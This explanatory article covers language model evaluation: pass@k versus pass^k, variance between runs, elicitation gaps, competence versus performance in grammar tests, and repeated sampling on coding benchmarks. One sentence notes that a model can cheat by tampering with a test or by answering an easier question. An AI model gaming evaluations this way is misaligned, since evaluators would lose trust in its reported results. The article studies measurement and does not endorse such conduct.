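# Separating latent capability from reliable performance in language model evaluation

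## Why occasional success is hard to interpret

Language model evaluation means giving an AI language model tasks and using the results to judge what it can do. Developers use it to decide what to release, governments to assess risks, and customers to choose between products. The results record *performance*, which is what the model did on the observed attempts, but people usually use them to draw conclusions about capability or reliability. *Capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does it on a given attempt. *Reliability* is how dependably it succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes to a task. Linguists have separated performance from underlying competence since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. The gap is unusually easy to see in language models because an evaluator can run the same model on the same task many times and watch it succeed on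 one attempt and fail on the next.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all of them open in August 2026. To score, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the official run, each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. GPT-6 Astra then made further, less systematic attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around it. Across all its attempts, it disproved conjecture #74 six times out of six and proved #126 four times out of four. It disproved #1, which dates from 1931, in two of four attempts, and proved #548 and #571 in one of three attempts each.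 It made between two and five attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

GPT-6 Astra proved #548, a conjecture about which trees a sufficiently dense graph must contain, in one of three attempts. The successful attempt cost $363 and took 20 hours, and the proof passed the checker. The other two produced nothing. Whether the model can prove the conjecture and whether a mathematician can rely on it to do so are different questions, and three attempts are very few for answering either. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, presents the repeated attempts only as a rough indication of how much the outcome varies.

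### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Both questions depend on the success probability p, the chance that one attempt at a particular task succeeds in a fixed setup. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define p for a fixed grader and a fixed agent. The agent includes the model, the environment it works in and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs its steps. For a given task, p is fixed but not known exactly. Repeating the attempt can change the outcome but doesn't change p. Changing the model, prompt, tools or grader gives a different p, so p measures how hard a task is for one agent and is weak evidence of how hard it is in general.

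Evaluators report three figures that derive from p:

- pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. For one task it is simply p.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, so pass^k = p^k.

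Milletarì and Kundu trace pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to a 2024 benchmark of agents that deal with customers. The two figures are equal at k = 1. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, pass@k rises towards 100% as k grows, while pass^k falls towards zero. Pass@k matters to someone who can try repeatedly and keep the one good result, and pass^k to someone who needs the job done properly every time.

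We can't determine a model's latent capability or its reliability from an average score alone. Suppose two models each score 50%. One solves each task with probability 0.5, while the other always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper: p = 0.5 on every task | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Specialist: p = 1 on half the tasks, p = 0 on the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

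Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score about 50% on a single run of the benchmark, so you can't distinguish them from that run alone. After a second run you can, because the first model will have mixed results on about half the tasks and the second model on none. With four attempts per task, the first model solves nearly every task at least once but only about one in sixteen all four times, while the second model solves the same tasks on every attempt.

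The pass@k and pass^k formulas apply to individual tasks, before any averaging over tasks. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of its tasks and 0.8 on the rest, for an average of 0.35. Putting that average straight into the formulas overstates pass@4, giving 82% instead of 69%, and understates pass^4, giving 1.5% instead of about 10%.

Real agents show both profiles. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, ran several models three times on an expense-reimbursement task and scored each run between 0 and 1. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time. Qwen's best run tied with Claude Opus, and an evaluator who ran the task only once might have ranked Qwen anywhere from joint first to joint last.

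### Why identical attempts differ

Some of the variation comes from how language models produce text. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the software draws one. In a long task, an unusual early draw can change the course of the whole attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The pass@1 score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters each draw, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even when they set it to zero.

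Variation between identical runs makes systems hard to compare, since many reported improvements are two or three points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this variation was measured on one benchmark under one set of conditions, so evaluators need to measure their own.

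Other differences come from the evaluator's choices, of which prompt wording is the most familiar. Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning often raises scores with no change to the model. The harness can also affect scores. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses with a plain single pass, running 17 engineering-simulation tasks five times each. Most of the gains came on tasks that the single pass already solved some of the time. Which harness scored better depended on the model and on whether the metric was pass@3 or pass^3.

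The effect of budget is harder to separate from chance, as the Erdős attempts show. Because of a pricing error, GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts in the official run each stopped after spending $545 to $572. The successful proof of #571 cost $617, so the official attempt may have failed because it ran out of money. The successful proof of #548 cost $363, far less than the failed official attempt, so chance is a more likely explanation there, though the setups were not identical.

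Grading faults can also make a model look less capable than it is. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at coding between two updates because the test could not handle a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the general point that one failed item does not by itself establish the cause, since an unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in reading the answer can each produce it.

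### Successes and failures as evidence

A model can succeed at a task without having the capability being tested. It may simply guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has p = 0.25, and over ten attempts it will hit the right answer at least once 94% of the time, so a high pass@k on such questions is very weak evidence of capability. A model may also have memorised the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset of causes and effects, which made its correct answers poor evidence of causal reasoning. They also discuss BERT, an earlier language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied on crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which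 the shortcuts failed. A model can also cheat, by tampering with the test or by answering an easier question than the one set.

The Erdős benchmark rules out most of these routes. Models don't find long formal proofs by guessing, and no solutions existed for them to memorise. The checker runs in a separate container, requires the submitted theorem to match the original statement exactly, rejects extra assumptions and replays the whole proof from scratch. A single success is therefore strong evidence that p is above zero in the setup that produced it. However, the protection against memorisation weakens as solutions are published, because they can end up in the training data of later models, which could then solve those problems by recall. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through a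 single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Even a genuine success is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." An announcement of one proof looks the same whether the model made three attempts or three thousand, but the two cases imply very different values of p.

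A failure can understate a model's capability, because the cause may lie entirely in the setup. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model could not finish the one aimed at industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives a clearer example. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in one test suite. On the sixth, it succeeded every time only after AISI removed the cap.

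The Erdős benchmark has a similar handicap, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, about unit distances in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A score can therefore be well below what more effort would have obtained. Evaluators call this shortfall an elicitation gap.

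Failures are weak evidence for a statistical reason as well. A model with success probability p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence an evaluator can rule out only those values of p for which that probability is below 5%, which leaves everything up to

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a p as high as about 26%, and a hundred failures in a hundred attempts with a p as high as about 3%. Some software will report the first case as a success rate of zero with a standard error of zero, because the usual formula uses the observed rate in place of the true one. Milletarì and Kundu warn that such a result does not establish that p is zero. Perfect records leave similar uncertainty. Six successes in six attempts, as on #74, are compatible with a p as low as 61%.

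For the 56 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra never settled, the ceiling on p, its chance of success per attempt, ranges from 78% after two failures to 45% after five. It is very unlikely that p is close to these ceilings for many of them, because if it were even 10% for all 56, the odds against 172 straight failures would have been about 74 million to one. But we cannot tell from the record which of the 56 the model is unable to settle and which it could settle with more attempts. Each ceiling also applies only to the setup that produced the failures, so even a hundred failures with one prompt and budget would put no limit on p with another.

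### What counts as being able to

Better estimates of p do not settle what "can" means. Harding and Sharadin start from the view, which they think most machine learning researchers hold, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. Because only some conditions have to work, failing under a bad setup doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, just as missing a forged Ming vase in bad lighting doesn't show that an expert can't spot forgeries.

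The word "reliably" rules out flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any answer a real model has given, so its pass@k on the same task approaches 100% as k grows without limit. If one possible success were enough to show a capability, UNIFORM would be capable of almost anything.

Harding and Sharadin think this view is still too generous, because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would give the right answer every time without adding anything. To exclude such cases, they borrow from an old philosophical analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. Their version for models requires background conditions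 in which, across a range of relevant queries, the output is reliably a success if it is best explained by its being directed at the task.

Saying that a model is "trying" to do a task means that this best explains its output, not that the model has will or intention. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same under other changes. If 24 replaces 23, a model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is following the instruction to say 57 will still say 57. If the user had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might also have produced 57. Writing "plus" instead of the plus sign may well change that number, but it should not change the answer of a model that is adding.

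The evaluator therefore runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for whether the model was trying, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under any one set of conditions. Refusals are discarded because a model that declines a task has not tried it. Harding and Sharadin recognise that the verdict is less certain when few outputs remain.

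The account has weak points, several of which the paper acknowledges. A purely behavioural test cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so half the test cannot be applied. A harder problem is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt, say, hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. The paper suggests requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result.

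The most consequential gap in their definition is that it requires reliability but sets no figure for "reliably". One lucky success does not meet it, so with one proof in three attempts, GPT-6 Astra's claim to #548 is doubtful. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only when p passes a threshold, in order to exclude lucky guesses. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance that exceeds a baseline and survives small rewordings. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) places a task in the model's "capability set" if the model ever produces a correct answer. That definition would include #548. A threshold of one half would exclude it on the present estimate, though the estimate is so imprecise that a few more attempts could reverse this. Two research groups can therefore agree about every run and still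 disagree about whether the model has the ability. It is safer to report the setup, the number of attempts and the number of successes, and let readers apply whichever definition they need.

Where the line should fall also depends on the stakes. Harding and Sharadin allow that, for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model does the harmful thing may be cause for concern. AISI's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview fits that view. The model completed the other simulated attack, a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, in three of ten attempts, and AISI concluded that it could at least attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. If p is 0.3, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once 97% of the time, while a security firm that needed the same model to complete four such exercises in a row would get that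 result less than 1% of the time.

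## Whether language models know grammar

People who know a language well still say "swimmed" for "swam", lose track of what they are saying and misunderstand long sentences. A linguist who treated every slip as a gap in the speaker's knowledge would describe the language wrongly. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky therefore separated *competence*, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge in actual situations, which also depends on memory, attention and chance errors. Linguists observe performance and must infer competence from it.

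Nested sentences show why Chomsky needed the distinction. "The letter that the man wrote was long" is easy to follow, but most readers struggle when a second clause is placed inside the first, as in "The letter that the man who the neighbours disliked wrote was long." Yet the same rule builds both sentences, and the second has a definite meaning. Chomsky argued that no particular rule of grammar could exclude such sentences. A cap on how often a rule applies would not exclude them either, because the same difficulty can arise when several different rules apply once each. He classed these sentences as grammatical but low in acceptability, and attributed the difficulty to limits such as memory. He also warned that speakers' reports about their own knowledge can be wrong, which matters when researchers ask a model whether a sentence is correct.

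Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that anyone comparing people with machines needs the precautions that psychologists take with infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. The staring test works because it doesn't require the motor control that infants lack. To make a comparison fair, researchers can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment, people had to label meaningless patterns using only an image classifier's labels. They agreed with the classifier's strange-looking answers more often than chance would predict.

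Testing under fair conditions can also confirm a difference in ability. A chimpanzee may fail to learn English only because its vocal tract can't make the sounds, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure.

### How paired sentences test grammar

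Researchers who want to know whether a model follows a grammatical rule usually avoid asking it. They compare the probabilities it gives to two nearly identical sentences. For the rule that an English verb agrees in number with its subject, the method works like this:

1. Write two sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".
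2. Run each sentence through the model and record the probability it gives to each word after the words before it.
3. Multiply these to get the probability of the whole sentence: P(w₁…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁).
4. Count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability.
5. Repeat with many pairs and report the share that came out correct. Guessing would give 50%.

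Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" a probability of 0.0004, then gives "studied" 0.01 in both cases. The opening words contribute the same factor to both sentences' probabilities, so the grammatical sentence is 50 times as probable and the model passes. Researchers often report the result as *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is about 5.6 bits higher for the ungrammatical sentence. The probability of one sentence alone would be weak evidence, because a long sentence on an odd topic is improbable whether or not it is grammatical. Comparing two nearly identical sentences cancels most of the effect of length and topic.

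A correct answer doesn't rule out shortcuts. A model could make each verb agree with the nearest noun, which is right most of the time. Researchers check for this with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearest noun has the wrong number. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews the early results. In 2016, a small network trained only to predict the next word made errors on about 7% of the simple cases, but did much worse than chance when four misleading nouns came between subject and verb. A few years later, BERT was nearly perfect on the same task. In 2018, another group replaced the content words with random ones to produce grammatical nonsense, and accuracy fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the networks had learned more than which words tend to occur together. On BLiMP, a 2020 collection of 67 types of sentence pair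 with 1,000 pairs of each, GPT-2 scored 81.5%, against an estimated 88.6% for an individual person.

All of these models are now obsolete, but their failures are still useful, because they show that a model can fail a paired test.

### Nested sentences and the effect of practice

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) applied the paired method to the kind of sentence that had interested Chomsky. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences in which one subject and verb come between another subject and its verb, such as "The keys that the man holds are…". The outer verb, "are", has to agree with "keys", and the inner verb, "holds", with "man". A longer version added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…". At each verb, they compared the probabilities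 the model assigned to the singular and plural forms.

On the short sentences, the largest model made almost no errors. On the long ones, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb when its singular subject stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". They stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though its subject was further away. In an earlier experiment with Italian sentences, by some of the same researchers, people also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fall short in recursive processing, the repeated application of a rule to its own output.

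A model that had learned nothing about agreement would be right about half the time. These models scored below chance because they were biased towards the plural. Lakretz and colleagues found that every model made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, a bias similar to one found in people.

Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that people and models had not taken the same test. As Millière recounts, people had received instructions, training examples and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put several example sentences before each test sentence, Chinchilla, a later and much larger model, did better than people, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reexamined the human data and found that people, despite their training, performed near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

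Both the examples and the model had changed between the experiments, so the improvement might have come from Chinchilla's size. Size seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-3, also far larger than GPT-2, had failed to beat chance on the hard sentences.

A more serious worry is that the examples taught the model something, such as a trick of matching the first verb to the second noun, instead of revealing what it already knew. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, report that the model also succeeded on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced, where such a simple trick is less likely to work. The same worry applies to the people, who performed near chance until they had some practice.

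### Asking a model whether a sentence is correct

Lakretz and Lampinen disagreed about the test conditions, but neither asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did so in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They used 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight phenomena that ranged from adjective order to nested clauses. They gave each sentence to three OpenAI models, preceded by the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Each model answered ten times per sentence, for a total of 2,400 answers.

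| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns follow from the first two, because half the sentences were grammatical. A model that always answered "yes" would get 50% right, and davinci3 came close to doing that. No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Each model accepted grammatical sentences 11 to 18 percentage points more often than ungrammatical ones, so its answers contained a little information about grammar. Dentella and colleagues' description of the models as insensitive to the violations is therefore a little too strong.

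The answers were also unstable. When a model answered the same question ten times, an average of 1.84 answers went against its own majority, out of a possible five. Random sampling would produce some of this instability, since the models ran at their default settings. But the instability doesn't explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's most common answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, which made the models' bias towards "yes" clearer.

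Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, with ten people assigned to each phenomenon. They were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences and answered more consistently. Their accuracy and consistency both improved with repetition.

Dentella and colleagues expected critics to say that the models had not understood the question. They answered that the models had never returned an error or a statement that they could not do the task. They also argued that if defenders of the models can reject any test that people pass and models fail, the claim that models have human-like language becomes unfalsifiable.

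Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, because a model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each original sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except nested clauses, where people score only 47.1%. The differences in surprisal also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. The correlations are negative because people are less likely to accept a sentence that is more surprising than its partner.

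Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It lists "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences of that type.

They then repeated the original question with the exact wording that people had seen, including an instruction to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. However, davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, so the wording did not explain their low accuracy. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were more accurate than people, even when scored with Dentella and colleagues' own answer key. Low accuracy on these questions was therefore specific to particular models from 2022 and early 2023, and later models had overcome it by 2024.

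According to Millière, Dentella and Leivada objected that the paired method is not a fair substitute, because nobody can take an equivalent measurement from a person and because a grammaticality judgement is an absolute verdict on one sentence, not a preference between two. Millière answers that relative probabilities still show whether a model is sensitive to a particular grammatical feature.

The objection does identify a weakness in the reply. Hu and colleagues removed both the question and the need for an absolute verdict, and either change might have raised the scores. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank that helps separate the two effects. Hu and Frank showed models both sentences of a pair and asked which was better, 1 or 2, so the question also required a comparison. Reading the probabilities directly still often gave better results, which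 suggests that the question itself lowers performance.

### Answers, probabilities and activations

He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, repeated this comparison and also measured *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They tested three small open models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, each in a base version and a chat version tuned to follow instructions. For English grammar they used the BLiMP pairs. They asked each model which sentence of a pair was better, compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using the model's activations at the end of each sentence.

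On syntax, the models scored 56.1% when asked, barely above guessing, while the probe reached 97%. Scores based on probabilities generally fell in between. The chat versions did better than the base versions when asked about grammar, but the probe's scores hardly changed. Instruction tuning seems to have improved the models' ability to answer the question without adding much to what they encode about grammar. He and colleagues treat the probe as the closest measure of competence and conclude that even probabilities understate it.

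The probe's 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so some of the success may belong to the classifier and not to the language model. He and colleagues correct for this by training a second classifier on random vectors. If that one scores r, they multiply the probe's score by

1 + (0.5 − r)/0.5.

A random-vector score of 0.5 leaves the result unchanged, and a score of 0.6 reduces it by a fifth. But unlike real activations, random vectors carry no information about the words in a sentence, so the correction can't show how much the probe relies on superficial patterns in the wording.

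A probe may also find information that the model does not use. Millière cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers deleted grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and measured how much its ordinary predictions worsened. Deleting information that a probe could read easily did not always affect the predictions much.

### When a failure can be excused

Millière and Rathkopf define competence, for machines, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. One of two errors they say evaluators make about competence is *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else may have prevented success. The cause may be a demand of the test (such as having to answer a question about grammar), too little computation before the answer, or another process inside the network. For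 example, small models trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can develop a general method and still fail on new problems because memorised answers interfere until further training removes them.

The other error is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a model's success because the model achieved it in an unfamiliar way. The test is whether the method works on new cases. A model that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that relies on an enormous table of memorised sums cannot, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

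Dentella and colleagues come close to this second error when they argue that models cannot master grammaticality because they work from text collections and probabilities, neither of which, on Chomsky's view, can define it. But experiments can show whether a system that works from probabilities has learned a rule that extends to new sentences, and the 2018 results on grammatical nonsense sentences are evidence that it can. Their better argument is that models did worse on phenomena where structure is harder to recover from word order, which bears directly on how general the method is.

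Their charge of unfalsifiability is the main objection to the distinction. If an evaluator can dismiss any failure as "mere performance", no result could count against a model. To answer the objection, an evaluator who blames performance must name a specific interfering factor, give evidence for it that is independent of the failure, and show that the model succeeds when the factor is removed. Millière and Rathkopf add that the factor must be conceptually separate from the ability under test. The remedy also must not supply the missing ability, which is why it matters whether Lampinen's examples taught Chinchilla a trick.

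Some excuses fail this standard. Nim's vocal tract was a reasonable excuse for his lack of syntax until sign language removed that obstacle and syntax still didn't appear. Firestone gives a similar case from machine vision. Image-recognition networks of the late 2010s could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considered the available excuses, including limited answer options and images designed to suit people, found that none applied, and concluded that the difference was probably real.

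Lampinen's reply largely meets the standard. The human learning curve is independent evidence that a lack of practice lowers scores on these sentences, and Chinchilla succeeded when given examples in the prompt. Its success undermines the claim that language models of this general design, unlike people, can't handle long nested clauses. But Chinchilla is a different model from GPT-2, whose errors may still reflect a real limit.

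Hu and colleagues' reply is stronger in this respect, because the same models, davinci2 and davinci3, failed when asked and passed when the researchers compared probabilities. Hu and Frank's experiment provides separate evidence that the question lowers scores. The charge of unfalsifiability doesn't hold for the paired test either, because models can fail it, as GPT-2 did on Lakretz and colleagues' nested sentences. Dentella and colleagues did not rule out the question as the cause of the models' failures before inferring that the models had not learned the rules. They gave people and models the same question, but it can be much harder for one than for the other.

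The reply doesn't change the observations that davinci2 and davinci3 gave poor and inconsistent judgements and that better wording didn't fix them. Whether the probabilities show an ability that these models couldn't express depends on the ability. If the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities, a model that gives "has" 50 times the probability of "have" will write "has" about 50 times as often at that point. Its command of agreement therefore shows whenever it writes. Davinci3 couldn't report on grammar when asked, but that is a separate ability, just as Chomsky separated what speakers know from what they can say about it. Activations are weaker evidence than probabilities, because the information in them may never affect the output.

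Researchers now make the same argument about abilities other than grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. A base model that can't answer in the required format may still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions.

The practical consequences for someone choosing a model depend on how they will use it. A publisher that checked grammar by asking davinci3 Dentella and colleagues' question would have received a wrong answer 44% of the time on the study's sentences, whatever probabilities the model assigned to them. Software that compared the probabilities of alternative wordings could have got much better results from the same model.

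## Solving a programming problem once in many tries

A paired grammar test has only two candidate sentences, so researchers can read the probability of each directly from the model. A programming problem has too many correct solutions to add up all their probabilities, so researchers sample many programs from the model, run them and count how many work. This method brought pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, into wide use.

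### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. The team scored generated code by whether it worked. Earlier researchers had mostly scored it by its resemblance to a reference solution, which penalises correct programs written in a different way. The team's test, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems, each of which gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, 7.7 on average, which run the function on particular inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems, and Codex could have memorised those solutions.

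The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 70.2% at least once. The paper gives the success probability p for three of the problems, and the pass@k formula shows how much repetition helps with each:

| Problem | p | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 84% | over 99.9% |
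| Decode text scrambled in groups of three characters | 0.005 | 5% | 39% |

Chen and colleagues argued that drawing many samples approximates how programmers try several approaches and fix bugs. The comparison is loose because each sample is generated independently, without the information from earlier failed tests that a programmer would use.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also reports that the best temperature depends on k, the number of samples. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature makes the samples more varied and a large set of them more likely to include a correct one. The pass@1 and pass@100 that a paper reports for one model may therefore come from different temperatures, and so from different chances that a single sample is correct.

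### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues drew a larger batch of n samples, usually 200, and worked out what share of all possible groups of k samples from that batch would contain a success. If c of the n samples are correct:

1. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n, where C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!).
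2. A group contains no success only if all k of its members come from the n − c failures. There are C(n − c, k) such groups.
3. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). This is the estimate of pass@k for one problem.
4. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all the problems.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. Any group of k samples consists of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of groups without a success is therefore also (1 − p)^k.

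Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 20 samples, and we want to estimate pass@5. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible groups of five samples, of which C(18, 5) = 8,568 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/20 = 0.1, straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41.0%. This is too low because it treats the five samples as if they were drawn from the batch with replacement, so the same failed program can use up two of the five attempts.

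An evaluator doesn't know p, and substituting the success rate observed in a batch gives an estimate that is too low on average. If the true p is 0.1, the correct answer is 41.0%, but a batch of 20 will often contain no successes, or one, or four, instead of two. Batches with too few successes lower the estimate by more than batches with too many raise it. Over many batches, the substituted figure averages 37.8%, while the unbiased estimate averages 41.0%. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall didn't fully disappear even when n was more than five times k.

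### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took repeated sampling much further. The title refers to the monkeys who, given unlimited time at a typewriter, eventually produce Shakespeare. They used five sets of tasks:

- GSM8K, grade-school maths word problems
- MATH, harder maths word problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, maths problems that require a formal proof in Lean
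- CodeContests, competitive programming problems
- SWE-bench Lite, real faults in public software projects

They drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt involves many steps. The share of problems solved at least once rose on all five. Some of the largest increases came from weak models:

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
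| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system of the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. These models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows that a model can fail on one attempt at many problems it is able to solve.

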